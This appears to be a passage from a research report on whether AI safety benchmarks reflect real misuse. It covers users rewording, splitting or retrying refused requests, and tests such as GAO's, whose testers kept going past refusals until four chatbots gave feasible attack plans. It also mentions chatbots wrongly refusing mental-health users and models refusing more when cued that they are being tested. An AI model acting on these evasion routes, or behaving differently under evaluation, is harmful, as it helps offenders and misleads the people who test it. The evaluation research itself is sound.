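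Many users also leave after getting an answer, so the refusal didn't cause all of the 86% to leave. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so they may refuse a request one day and answer it the next. Kireyev used this randomness to estimate the effect of a refusal. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and user group, a refusal made another message less likely by about 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, it had no clear effect. For a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, the estimates imply that about 14% of users continued after a refusal and that about 28% of the same users would have continued after an answer. With that model, short refusals discouraged users from continuing more than long ones did.

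Users who left a conversation hadn't necessarily given up, because they could start a new one. Kireyev matched refused requests with similar requests that the same model had answered. In the three largest groups, both requests came from the same internet address in around 80% of the pairs. This means that for more than a fifth of GPT-3.5's refusals, someone at the same address got an answer to a similar request in another conversation. The pairs don't show which conversation came first, so some of these people may have had their answer before the refusal. Even so, the 11% probably underestimates how often people try again.

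Few of these users are known offenders. One refused request was for a story in which a cartoon character hypnotises her cousin. Some users were testing the models and may have enjoyed getting past a refusal more than a fraudster would. The newest model in the analysis dates from April 2025, and all the conversations are in English. Some users appear many times, so the table describes refusals and can't be read as percentages of people.

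Innocent people reword their requests too. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) reports on people who used chatbots for mental health support and felt misunderstood when the chatbots refused their requests. One had been talking about how alcohol affects people as they age, and the chatbot treated this as a request for medical advice. Several wanted a chance to explain what they meant. A company that treated every reworded request as a sign of bad intent would flag people like them.

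### Splitting, waiting and going elsewhere

The published cases show that some offenders reword or split a request after a refusal, but not how often. The hacker with the capture-the-flag story reworded his question, and the Russian-speaking malware operator asked for harmless-looking pieces instead. Google and OpenAI had these cases to report because the offenders kept trying, and investigators would have had much less to notice if they had left after the first refusal.

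Waiting is even harder to study because, in a log that covers one conversation or one evening, someone who comes back a week later looks the same as someone who gave up. None of these studies measured how often people come back.

Former Boko Haram members described switching accounts and switching models after refusals. Only someone who can link a user's activity before and after a switch can see it. OpenAI found the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account only after the shooting.

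No study seems to have tracked whether people turn to a search engine, a manual or a forum after a chatbot refuses them. For many tasks, switching would take little effort. Even the novices who had access to AI models in the 2026 laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. If an offender can find the instructions there, a refusal may only change where he gets them.

A misuse session can be long because the model kept helping, so length alone doesn't show how persistent an offender is. The Missouri student talked to ChatGPT for about an hour after damaging the cars, and ChatGPT kept helping. The attacker whose agents breached 14 companies left more than 1,000 sessions, but that total doesn't show how often the attacker tried again after a refusal. Measuring persistence would require counting the tries after each refusal, and most published accounts don't say how many refusals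 there were.

### How several tries add up

If each try has a probability p of getting the help and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model gives the help 17% of the time, someone who tries five times has about a 61% chance (1 − 0.83⁵) of getting it at least once. A tester who reported only the 17% would make the model look much safer against this person than it is.

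Real tries aren't independent, because some requests are easier to refuse than others. If a model never answers half of the requests in a test and answers the other half 34% of the time, the average is still 17%, but the chance of success within five tries is only about 44%, because retrying never works on half of the requests. If the model always answered 17% of the requests and never answered the rest, five tries would do no better than one.

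A refusal can show people what they have to change, so a second try may have a better chance than the first. But if the user continues the same conversation, the refusal stays in the model's context and could make it more likely to refuse again. Testers therefore have to measure the success rate separately for each try.

People who drop out lower the figure further. Let q be the probability that someone tries again after a refusal. To reach the second try, a person must fail the first and decide to continue, which has a probability of (1 − p)q. The chance of success within n tries becomes

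p × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹), where r = (1 − p)q.

With p at 17% and a limit of five tries, the result depends heavily on q.

| Chance of trying again after each refusal | Chance of success within five tries |
|---|---|
| 11% | 19% |
| 50% | 29% |
| 90% | 52% |
| 100% | 61% |

The first row uses the share of refusals in Kireyev's data that led to another try in the same conversation. At that rate, a single-shot test would be nearly right, since 19% is close to 17%. For a group that almost never gives up, the same test would miss about two thirds of the successes.

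This calculation uses the same q for everyone, but the Pornhub data suggest that persistence is concentrated in a minority. If 11% of people kept trying until they succeeded or had made five tries, and everyone else stopped after one refusal, the overall chance of success would be about 22%. Almost a quarter of the successes would come after the first try, all from the persistent 11%.

A misuse test therefore needs to measure both how often each try succeeds and how often people give up. Testers can measure the success rate by sending requests to a model, but the rate of giving up has to come from records of real people, because a simulated user persists for as long as its instructions say. Testers also need a separate rate of giving up for each kind of offender. A man who clicked an advertisement out of curiosity can easily close the page, but a scam-centre worker whose supervisor is waiting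 for a translated message will probably ask again.

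## How do standard safety benchmarks phrase harmful requests?

AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT are among the most widely used sets of harmful requests. Most of their requests are about a sentence long and openly harmful. Researchers built them in 2023 and 2024 mainly to compare methods of attacking models, which is easier with requests that models normally refuse.

These benchmarks are old by now, but researchers still use them as tests and as seed material for newer ones. Golchin and Wetter counted more than 5,700 papers that cite AdvBench, HarmBench or the main benchmarks derived from them, such as JailbreakBench. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests include 18 from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench or a 2023 competition whose requests HarmBench incorporated. StrongREJECT took about a tenth of its requests from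 AdvBench. A tester who runs all four benchmarks therefore repeats some of the same requests. *Self-ReSET* (2026) still uses HarmBench and StrongREJECT to test models on "prompts containing clearly malicious keywords".

### Who wrote the requests

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvBench to test an automated attack that adds machine-generated text to a request. The researchers wrote some examples and had a language model generate the set of 520 instructions. They note that most models trained to avoid harmful content refuse such requests when asked directly. Without the attack, GPT-4 answered 8% of the requests they tried and Claude 2 answered none, so they could credit most of the later successes to the attack.

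Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) wrote most of the requests in *HarmBench* by hand, guided by a GPT-4 summary of four AI companies' usage policies. The benchmark has 510 requests, 110 of which include an image. The 200 "standard" requests are modelled on AdvBench and the 2023 competition.

Mazeika and colleagues removed or changed any request that many people might make for an innocent reason. Their example is encryption code, which both ransomware and security software use. This probably explains much of the overt wording. A bare request for a plumber's invoice would fail this filter, and the easiest way to make it pass would be to add the word "fake".

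Another 100 HarmBench requests come with supporting text, such as a profile of the person a misleading email is meant to persuade. Mazeika and colleagues consider these more realistic. One of them searched Google for answers to a sample of 20 and found none, but found answers to half of a sample from AdvBench. Models also complied with these requests considerably more often than with the standard ones. Golchin and Wetter's criticisms of HarmBench are based on the 200 standard requests, so they may not apply to these 100.

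Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wanted to fix faults in earlier sets, which contained repetitive requests, questions nobody could answer and requests that models answered anyway. About 70% of StrongREJECT's 313 requests are new. Someone with internet access had to be able to write a good answer within an hour, so that graders could check the replies. The grader scores a reply as

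(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A reply that doesn't refuse and scores 0.75 for being specific and 0.25 for being convincing gets 0.5. A vague answer therefore earns little, whereas HarmBench counts any clear attempt at the task as a success, even if the code it contains doesn't work.

Souly and colleagues kept only requests that the leading models of the time refused. This is sensible for testing attacks, but those models were bound to score close to zero on the unaltered requests, because any harmful requests they would have answered were left out. The benchmark can still show that a new model is worse at refusing than its predecessors, but a low compliance rate on it isn't an estimate of how often the model helps offenders.

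The requests are also short. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that HarmBench's 400 text requests average about 18 tokens (words or parts of words) and that the longest has 39. The long stories on partner-surveillance forums and the code that hackers pasted into ChatGPT are longer than any of these requests.

### The words that keep coming up

Golchin and Wetter combined AdvBench with HarmBench's standard requests and listed the 40 most common single words, two-word sequences and three-word sequences. They left out words like "write" and "create", which only tell the model what to do. The remaining sequences included "without getting caught" and "commit identity theft".

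Triggering cues, the words and phrases that signal harm in a request, can be divided into two kinds. An inherent cue, such as "steal", has a negative meaning almost wherever it appears. A contextual cue signals harm only because of the request around it. Someone planning a surprise party could write "without getting caught", but in a request about fraud the phrase shows that the asker expects trouble. A simple word list could catch most inherent cues, but a model has to use the whole request to interpret a contextual one.

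Some of their contextual cues are doubtful. They count "tutorial" and "step-by-step instructions" as wording that benchmark writers use to trigger safeguards, but people might use these words when asking how to do almost any practical task. The pupils on the jihadist explosives course wanted a tutorial and would probably have called it one. This doesn't settle whether offenders avoid the more incriminating phrases.

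The lists also don't show what share of requests contains a cue. AdvBench supplied 520 of the 720 requests (72%), and it repeats some phrases so often that they rank higher in the lists. The lists may therefore mostly reflect the style of the one language model that wrote AdvBench's requests in 2023.

### Counting near-copies

To measure this repetition, Golchin and Wetter used a small language model that turns each request into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Requests with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. For two vectors a and b, the cosine similarity is

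(a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|).

The cosine similarity of two requests is 1 when their vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Golchin and Wetter calculated it for every pair of requests in a benchmark (134,940 pairs for AdvBench). They counted a request as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other request reached a chosen threshold, and as unique otherwise.

No threshold is obviously right, so they repeated the calculation on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, for comparison. For each benchmark, they drew a random sample of the same number of GSM8K problems, because an item in a larger set has more chances to match another.

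More than 45% of AdvBench requests were near-identical to another request in the set at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and more than 11% were at 0.99. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of the maths problems. HarmBench had much less duplication, with 16% of its standard requests duplicated at 0.85, compared with 3.5% of the maths problems. Golchin and Wetter removed duplicates at a threshold of 0.9 for their own experiments, which cut AdvBench from 520 requests to 207 and removed none from HarmBench.

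AdvBench's repetitiveness doesn't depend on the choice of maths problems as the comparison, because Kaur's comparison with ordinary chatbot queries gave a similar result. Maths problems alone may not be a fair comparison, since each is a small story with its own people and objects, while most benchmark requests are single-sentence orders.

Repeated requests give some harms far more weight than others in a benchmark's score. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of AdvBench's 520 requests ask for bomb-making instructions. A model that reliably refuses them earns almost 5% of the total score, 24 times as much as it earns for refusing a request that appears once. Many researchers test on a small sample of AdvBench to save time, and a random sample of 50 would contain about two of these requests.

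Near-copies of a request can be useful if the tester groups them. A model may refuse one wording and answer another, though Golchin and Wetter say that one refusal is enough to judge a whole group. A tester could count each group as one request and report how often the model's responses within it are inconsistent.

### What happens without the cues

When Golchin and Wetter rewrote AdvBench requests to remove triggering cues, the average compliance rate of ten models rose from about 4% to 88%.

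However, the rewriting changed the setting of the requests as well as their vocabulary, so the experiment shows that these models' refusals were fragile but not how much of the rise came from vocabulary. Claude Opus 5's failures with fiction and role-play suggest that a change of setting could have a large effect by itself. To separate the two effects, Golchin and Wetter would have needed two more versions of each request, one with new words in the original setting and one with the original words in a new setting.

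Grading errors are unlikely to explain a rise this large. GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and judged whether the replies served the original aim, which could have led it to count too many replies as doing so. But on a sample of 100 replies, its safety judgments matched the majority view of three human experts 90% of the time.

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) comes closer to the missing control in one version of its requests. A language model rewords each harmful request as an ordinary user might put it, with instructions to keep the intent the same and add no role-play, excuses or persuasion. The reworded requests still state their purpose, so comparing them with the originals would show whether artificial phrasing matters. It wouldn't show what happens when users leave the purpose out, as many scammers did.

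### Other benchmarks

Many other benchmarks are narrow too. In their January 2026 review of 210 safety benchmarks, Yu and colleagues found that 170 (81%) test only risks that their makers had defined in advance. Another 33 are designed to find new examples of familiar risks, and only two are designed to find risks that nobody had foreseen. A fixed list of fraud requests that shows whether a model refuses to explain identity theft can't reveal that scam centres mostly want translations, unless someone already knows this and adds translations to the list.

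The review also found that 166 benchmarks (79%) use pass or fail as their main or only measure. Pass-or-fail scoring counts a forged membership card the same as a working bomb recipe. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. 72 benchmarks (34%) state which risks they leave out.

Yu and colleagues recommend combining failure rates with estimates of how common each kind of request is in real use. If two models each fail on 5% of a benchmark's requests, but the requests one model fails on are ten times as common among its users, that model would give harmful help about ten times as often.

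### Published requests and fresh ones

These benchmarks are public, so a model may have seen the exact requests during training and learned to refuse them without learning to refuse the same requests in other words. Researchers call this contamination, and it could make a model look safer than it is. It could also make a model look less safe than it is, because papers sometimes print a request alongside a harmful reply, and a model trained on those papers might become more likely to answer that request.

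*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten safety filters that screen requests. All ten were less accurate on 145 newly written prompts than on published ones. Accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8% for the filter with the highest overall accuracy, but by only 6.5 percentage points for another.

Contamination may explain part of this drop, but the two groups of prompts also differed in style and content. More than half of the new prompts were disguised as business or research questions, which are harder to recognise as harmful than undisguised requests. The 1,300 published prompts also seem to include several hundred innocent conversations, which a filter gets right by letting them through. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 were harmful. A better test would compare published requests with new ones on the same subjects and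 in the same style.

Even then, a difference in the results wouldn't prove contamination, because models may simply be sensitive to wording. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that models sometimes answered a published factual question correctly and failed on a reworded version, as you would expect if they had memorised the original. But in many other cases they failed on the published wording and succeeded on the new one. The questions weren't safety requests, but the same problem could affect refusals, so a tester would need many rewordings of each request.

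A model might also recognise a well-known request as a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) gave four models a cue that they were in a safety evaluation, in English and five Indian languages. Refusals of harmful prompts rose by 13.8 percentage points on average, and refusals of innocent ones by 3.9. A cue that never used the words "test" or "evaluation" also raised refusals. The researchers added the cues themselves, so the results don't show that models recognise AdvBench. If models do recognise it, they may appear safer on it than they are with real users.

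### The case for blunt requests

Tests made of blunt requests are quick and cheap to run. Souly and colleagues could run a dozen attack methods on all of StrongREJECT and grade the replies in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar. A company can therefore repeat such a test every time it changes a model, which would be much harder with tests that experts build from real cases.

Standard benchmarks also make results comparable. Mazeika and colleagues looked at ten earlier papers on automated attacks and found at least nine different ways of testing the attacks. Changing only the permitted length of a model's reply could move the success rate by up to 30%. Using one fixed set of requests and rules let the researchers compare 18 attacks on 33 models.

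Clear requests are also easier to grade. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study, graders' results varied least on requests from StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, whose makers looked for specific, achievable tasks. Results varied almost twice as much on requests from HarmEval, whose makers selected for highly toxic language. A benchmark writer can therefore leave out the toxic language and still write requests specific enough to grade.

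The same study suggests that these benchmarks can identify very safe and very unsafe models. Of the 13 models, one stayed among the three safest whichever benchmark's requests and grader the study used, and two whose refusal training had been removed stayed among the four least safe. The order in the middle was much less reliable, and one model adapted for finance moved nine places. For a buyer choosing between two middling models, a small difference in scores is therefore weak evidence that one is safer.

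Finally, blunt requests test the most basic kind of refusal. Some people do ask openly for help with a crime. Models still differ on this test in Golchin and Wetter's results for the unaltered requests, which exclude near-copies and cover ten models for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Lowest compliance rate | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0% | 3.9% | 17.9% |
| HarmBench, standard requests | 0.5% | 10.6% | 36% |
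| StrongREJECT | 0% | 3.5% | 20.5% |

A fast version of Grok 4 had all three of the highest compliance rates. It complied with 36% of HarmBench's standard requests, which is enough to show a problem without a more realistic test. GPT-4o complied with only 0.5% of the same requests, but that result doesn't show how it would respond to a fraudster who never mentions fraud.

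## What have tests modelled on real cases found?

In 2026 three organisations outside the AI industry published tests based on attacks that people have carried out or might plausibly attempt. Tech Against Terrorism sent single requests to 27 models for its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. For *Killer Apps*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, worked with CNN on conversations in which researchers posed as boys planning violence. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes covert attempts to get attack plans from four popular chatbots in *Artificial Intelligence*.

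AI companies' own results on extremism are hard to compare. GNET found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 lists extremism as a category of forbidden content, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 went through a red-teaming scenario on it, but neither company defines the word there. Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash has no similar language.

| | Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, first round | *Killer Apps* | GAO's covert tests |
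|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 27 models | Ten chatbots | Four chatbots |
| Published | July 2026 | March 2026 | November 2026 |
| Who seems to be asking | Someone with a harmful purpose, a research purpose or none | A distressed 13-year-old boy | Someone who wants a complete attack plan |
| Length | One request | Several turns | Up to 12 hours |
| After a refusal | The test ends | Graders count it as a refusal | The testers continue |
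| Main result | About a third of responses gave uplift | Eight of ten chatbots helped in more than half of responses | All four gave a feasible plan |

### What the testers took from life

Tech Against Terrorism describes its prompts as "drawn from real terrorist use cases", which is true of the topics, but the testers wrote the wording themselves. They listed about 150 ways terrorists can misuse AI and covered 26 in the first round. They wrote each request in three versions, all in English, and gave the model no chance to ask questions. The test included nothing like Boko Haram's relayed questions or the Pirkkala attacker's months of searches.

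In a larger second round, some of the wording was less like that of real offenders. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, some prompts opened with "I am a terrorist and I intend to cause mass harm". Even the most open offenders in the public cases didn't introduce themselves like this. The Missouri student described what he had done to some cars, and the Iranian propagandists named their employers. The declaration is still useful for testing a minimum standard of refusal, because it rules out an innocent interpretation of the request.

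*Killer Apps* imitated the way a conversation develops, with the user revealing troubles and interests before asking the practical question. Its 18 scenarios involved school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. These are familiar kinds of attack, but the conversations weren't transcripts of real chats.

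The covert tests resemble real cases mainly in that the testers kept going after a refusal. Their topics came from discussions with experts rather than from a set of cases, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). One scenario was a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and the other was an attack on the electrical grid. Two of the plans involved a bomb in a vehicle, as in Las Vegas and Palm Springs.

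### Changing only the stated purpose

In the first round of the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, each request had three versions that asked for the same technical content. One stated a harmful purpose, one mentioned no particular harm and one claimed that the user was a researcher. Tech Against Terrorism found that compliance was 17% for the version with a harmful purpose and 42% for the version that claimed the user was a researcher.

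This is cleaner evidence than Golchin and Wetter's rewritten requests, which changed the setting as well as the vocabulary. It shows that the reason a user gives can more than double the average compliance rate for the same request. Several state-linked hackers have used this pretext, claiming to be students or researchers. The best-documented pretext among terrorists is a film, and a test that used it might get a different figure.

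A genuine researcher might also send the research version. The benchmark treats every request as harmful, so it counts any help for that researcher as a failure. This is reasonable for bomb instructions, where helping one attacker could do more harm than refusing many academics. It is less clearly right for a question about how extremist groups protect their communications, which someone studying terrorism might need answered.

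Tech Against Terrorism's announcement gives no compliance rate for the version with no stated purpose. For fraud and hacking, that would be the most useful of the three numbers, because bare requests are probably the most common kind there. The other results allow only a rough calculation. Full refusals made up 57% of all responses, and hedged compliance made up 15%. Suppose the three versions were equally common. If every reply other than a full refusal counts as compliance, the overall rate was 43%, and the missing rate must be

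3 × 43% − 17% − 42% = 70%.

If hedged replies don't count, the overall rate was 28% and the same calculation gives 25%. Bare requests could therefore have been refused more often than research requests or much less often. A tester shouldn't assume that the missing figure is halfway between 17% and 42%.

The reported size of the test is similarly ambiguous. The testers graded nearly 2,500 responses in total, or about 92 per model. The press release says that 27 models faced "almost 2,500 single-shot prompts", which could mean 2,500 different prompts for each model. That would have produced about 67,500 responses, so the press release almost certainly counts a prompt again each time the testers sent it to another model.

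Each model gave 92 responses and each request had three versions, so the test used about 31 different requests, little more than one for each of the 26 kinds of misuse. If a model complied with 42% of 31 requests, the 95% margin of error would be about 17 percentage points either way. The averages across all the models are more reliable, but they still depend on a small set of requests. Tech Against Terrorism ranked Claude and Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi, as the safest, but the choice of requests could easily explain the differences between models in the middle of its ranking.

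The averages also depend on which models the testers included. Two of the 27 were community-made versions with their refusal training removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If anything but a full refusal counts as compliance, leaving these two out would reduce the overall rate from 43% to about 39%. Only four were closed models, which people must use through a company's service. At least six of the seven lone-attacker cases set out earlier involved ChatGPT, so an average that weights every model equally doesn't estimate how often lone attackers get help.

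The results by subject are easier to compare with what real offenders asked about. The models refused around 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and obtaining firearms. They complied with roughly two thirds of requests about operational security, which includes avoiding detection. The Pirkkala attacker used a knife and looked up how to conceal evidence, and Livelsberger asked how to buy a phone without identifying himself. A benchmark made up mostly of requests for bomb recipes would make these models look safer than they are when offenders like these use them.

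Some of the difference between subjects may be justified, however. Far more people have an innocent reason to ask about buying a knife than about making a bomb, so a model that refused both equally often would refuse many people who want a knife for cooking.

### Intent that builds up over several turns

CCDH and CNN tested whether chatbots would notice a person's intentions from what he had said earlier. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that the researchers created accounts for two 13-year-old users, one in the United States and one in Ireland, and collected 720 responses. That is 72 per chatbot, with four for each scenario. They tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, other assistants such as Copilot and Meta AI, and companion apps such as Replika.

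The researchers posed as distressed users and gradually steered the conversations towards violence, according to Android Authority. Their messages contained clues to a motive, which ASIS International lists as racist remarks, antisemitic ideas, political divisions and the vocabulary of incels, an online subculture of men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships.

In one conversation, a user in Dublin asked about revenge on bullies, then about school stabbings in Europe, then for a map of a particular school, and then where to buy knives in the city. Claude refused and gave him crisis helplines. Its reply, which Gizmodo quotes, listed the earlier questions as the reason for refusing. Without those questions, the one about knives could have come from a cook, and a single-shot test would have had no way to distinguish the two.

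Only two of the chatbots, Claude and Snapchat's My AI, refused more than half the time. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, gave help in 100% of responses, and Meta AI did so in 97%. DeepSeek ended its advice on rifles with "Happy (and safe) shooting!", as quoted in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*.

Claude refused in 49 of its 72 responses (68%) but, according to ASIS International, discouraged violence in 76%, or about 55. So in at least five or six responses it discouraged the user without refusing. A grader who recorded only refusals would miss this. Trying to talk a troubled teenager out of violence could matter more than whether he gets the address of a shop.

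A high rate of help doesn't show whether a chatbot treated each question separately or connected them and helped anyway. Testers could learn more by also sending the last question in a new conversation. If the chatbot refused it just as often there, it would be reacting to knives rather than to the boy's intentions.

The signs of danger were easier to see in the Dublin conversation than in the Florida State University log, because all three earlier questions that Claude listed pointed to the same danger. A model that passes *Killer Apps* might still lose track of a threat that came up between questions about haircuts and homework, as in Ikner's log. To test this, researchers would have to include such everyday messages in their test conversations.

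The test was also designed around a user who reveals a motive. Livelsberger isn't known to have given one, and his questions about ammunition and fireworks alone would have given a chatbot much less reason to suspect him. The test user also appeared to be 13, which may have made the chatbots more cautious, so their results with an adult could be worse.

### Testers who keep trying

For its covert tests, GAO picked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok because they were the most popular in usage statistics from April 2026, then randomly assigned each to one of the two scenarios. Bot Mutiny notes that the results are labelled A to D and don't show which company's product gave which plan.

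Safeguards on all four platforms responded by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts, but GAO still got a plan from every platform in less than 12 hours. The plans included specific targets, locations, timing and methods. GAO then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the plans were feasible.

This is strong evidence about the worst case. One plan shows that a persistent person could get one, and four out of four makes it unlikely that the testers were just lucky. But the result doesn't give a success rate for persistent people in general. If every such attempt had the same chance of success, four successes in four attempts would still be compatible with a chance as low as 47%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Comparing the platforms would be even harder, since each faced only one scenario.

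A single-prompt test would have stopped at the first refusal, and all four platforms might have passed it. GAO's testers kept trying, which few of the users in Kireyev's chat logs did. The covert tests are therefore informative about someone like a trained Boko Haram member, but much less informative about a curious or impulsive user.

The investigators' situation probably also made them more persistent than an offender's would. They could record a suspended account as a result, but to someone planning a bombing, it could mean that a company was reading his messages and might call the police. Some offenders would stop there, while others, like the Tumbler Ridge attacker, would open another account.

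Suspensions are worth counting separately from refusals. A benchmark that sends requests directly to a model usually measures only the model's replies, whereas the covert tests also set off safeguards in the companies' live services. If a company suspends an attacker after his tenth message, he has already received nine replies, but the company has a reason to investigate him. The Poipet and ScopeCreep cases showed how important such an investigation can be.

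### More than a search engine would give

All three sets of testers counted help that people could partly have found elsewhere, but they dealt with this differently. The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark makes the most explicit comparison. For each prompt, an AI agent runs the equivalent web searches and gathers what a competent person could find from public sources in a similar time. The graders then judge how much the model's reply adds to that material. For chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, they also consider whether the reply is accurate, since a confident but wrong answer gives no uplift.

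About a third of responses passed this test. Assuming no full refusals passed, roughly three quarters of the other responses gave uplift and a quarter were no better than a search. A compliance rate would count both groups as compliant. On the most dangerous weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one response that went beyond public information, and nine gave at least one that was accurate and detailed enough to act on. These are worst-case counts, because a single such response was enough for a model to be included.

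The choice of a "competent person" affects the result. A novice who doesn't know what to search for would find less than the agent, so the same reply would help him more. A member of an organised group might already have a manual and an instructor, and would gain less. The test also compares two pieces of text, not what people can do with them. In the 2026 laboratory trial, novices with AI models had plenty of text but did no better than the internet group on the core tasks.

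GAO acknowledges that the information in its plans wasn't new. It says the uplift came from saving time, because the platforms combined the information into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months", though the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. A firmer estimate of the uplift would need a second team to plan the same attacks without AI. Expert interviews can establish that a plan is feasible, but not that a person with no practice could carry it out.

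*Killer Apps* is the least informative of the three about uplift, because the boy in Dublin could have found a knife shop with any map app. His question tested whether a chatbot would keep helping someone who had given it good reason to worry. Doing so is a separate failure from revealing rare information, and a company couldn't excuse it by truthfully replying that the address was public.

### Conversations about justifying violence

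In several of the lone-attacker cases, the chatbot allegedly caused harm by agreeing with the user rather than by giving instructions. None of the three tests was designed mainly to measure this. Windeler and Rice's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a planned benchmark with that main purpose. Its makers are the Christchurch Call Foundation, which works against violent extremism online, and Digital Public Square, a non-profit that builds digital tools for public debate. They intended to publish results later in 2026.

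The researchers first write messages that someone vulnerable to radicalisation might send, based on public information about extremists. A simulated user then holds a conversation with the chatbot, in which it might glorify a terrorist attack, build an argument for extremism or present violence as the answer to a grievance. Finally, judges score the whole conversation against a rubric that the researchers wrote with specialists. The researchers plan to compare AI judges with human experts, whose verdicts will be the standard.

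A panel checks whether the scenarios are realistic. It includes researchers and people who work directly with those leaving violent extremism. Panel members are much better placed than most benchmark writers to notice when a simulated recruit sounds wrong. But they mostly know how such people talk to other people rather than to AI, and they judge whether the scenarios are realistic, not whether the scores predict harm. Comparing the simulated conversations with real logs would be a stronger check.

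Few logs of real offenders' conversations with AI exist. Windeler and Rice give the Tumbler Ridge shooting as one reason for the project and say that the attacker allegedly planned it with ChatGPT. None of her messages are public, so no scenario can copy their wording or the course of the conversation. The Florida State University log would be a better model because it contains months of messages about loneliness and politics, as well as questions about guns.

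Another problem is that the simulated user's responses depend on its instructions and training. Real people change their minds, get bored or go to bed, and a good reply from a chatbot might make any of these more likely. If the simulated user never calms down, the benchmark can measure whether the chatbot avoids encouraging violence, but not whether it talks anyone out of it.

### Company replies and newer models

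Most of the companies in *Killer Apps* responded to the findings, and Gizmodo reports that Meta and Microsoft said they had made fixes. After the covert tests, company officials generally told GAO they would keep improving safety. The results may therefore no longer hold, though none of these replies shows that they were wrong when the tests were run.

The CCDH researchers ran their tests in November and December 2025, and GAO ran its tests in spring 2026. Anthropic alone has since released Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. The old percentages shouldn't be used as evidence for or against these models. Rerunning the original 18 scenarios would show whether the companies had fixed those conversations, though a company could do that by training on the published examples. New scenarios with different grievances and weapons would better test whether chatbots had learned to recognise the pattern.

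Tech Against Terrorism has published newer results, but they can't show a trend, because they give the share of models that failed under a strict new rule, while the first round's figure of one third was a share of responses. CBS News reported in October 2026 that three in five of more than 130 models had failed. A model failed if it gave "one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject" or scored below 90 out of 100. If the test contained 100 mass-casualty requests and the answers were independent, a model that gives a complete answer to one such request in 100 would have a 63% chance of failing, even without counting its score.

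The October results also show how much a high score can depend on the type of test. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 97 out of 100, according to The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026). But Meta AI, the company's chatbot, had given help in 97% of responses in *Killer Apps*. These are different products, so the results don't contradict each other, but a buyer who saw only one could get a very misleading idea of Meta's safeguards.

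For models that anyone can download, a safer new version doesn't replace the old one. The same Llama model scored about 3 after someone removed its safeguards. Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 collections of files on Hugging Face that advertised uncensored or unprotected models. Hugging Face replied that it regularly moderates content that breaks its rules, but that some of the group's recommendations could undermine open research. Meta said its models undergo safety evaluations and its policies forbid harmful uses.

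The Express Tribune also reports that the researchers found no evidence of terrorists or extremists using the tested models, apart from one extremist chatbot. This probably refers to the models without safeguards, since the group's incident tracker includes attacks in which people used commercial chatbots. So far, the offenders in the public record have mostly used the same products as the general public.

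## Which features should a benchmark reproduce, and in what proportions?

A benchmark can't copy every feature of how offenders ask for help, so testers have to choose. A feature matters if offenders' requests vary in it and the variation changes how models respond. The table ranks eight features by these two criteria and by how easily a tester could include them. The ranking is a judgement, because for most features nobody has measured the effect separately.

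| Rank | Feature | Field evidence | Effect on results | How to build it in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stated purpose | Strong that offenders state it, hide it or leave it out; weak on how often | Large, with the technical content held fixed | Write each request with the true purpose, with a pretext and with none |
| 2 | Session length | Strong: many cases run to dozens or thousands of messages | Large for people who keep trying; unknown for long everyday chats | Follow a case from its first message, small talk included, and allow further tries |
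| 3 | Task size | Strong for fraud and hacking, thin for violence | Probably large, but the evidence is mostly companies' own accounts | Split an operation into the pieces offenders ask for, then grade the pieces and the whole |
| 4 | Language and spelling | Strong for language, moderate for spelling | Differs from model to model for language; unknown for spelling | Have native speakers write the requests, mistakes included |
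| 5 | Vocabulary | Mixed: some offenders are blunt | Large in an experiment that also changed the setting | Use offenders' own words where a record exists |
| 6 | The asker's own materials and limits | Moderate: a few detailed cases | Unknown | Give the asker particular equipment, skills and gaps in knowledge |
| 7 | Changes of account or model | Strong for hackers and organised groups | Large for the offender, but one model's score can't show it | Run one session across several accounts and models |
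| 8 | Timing | Moderate: several cases have dates | Unknown | Mention that the act has already happened if the offender would |

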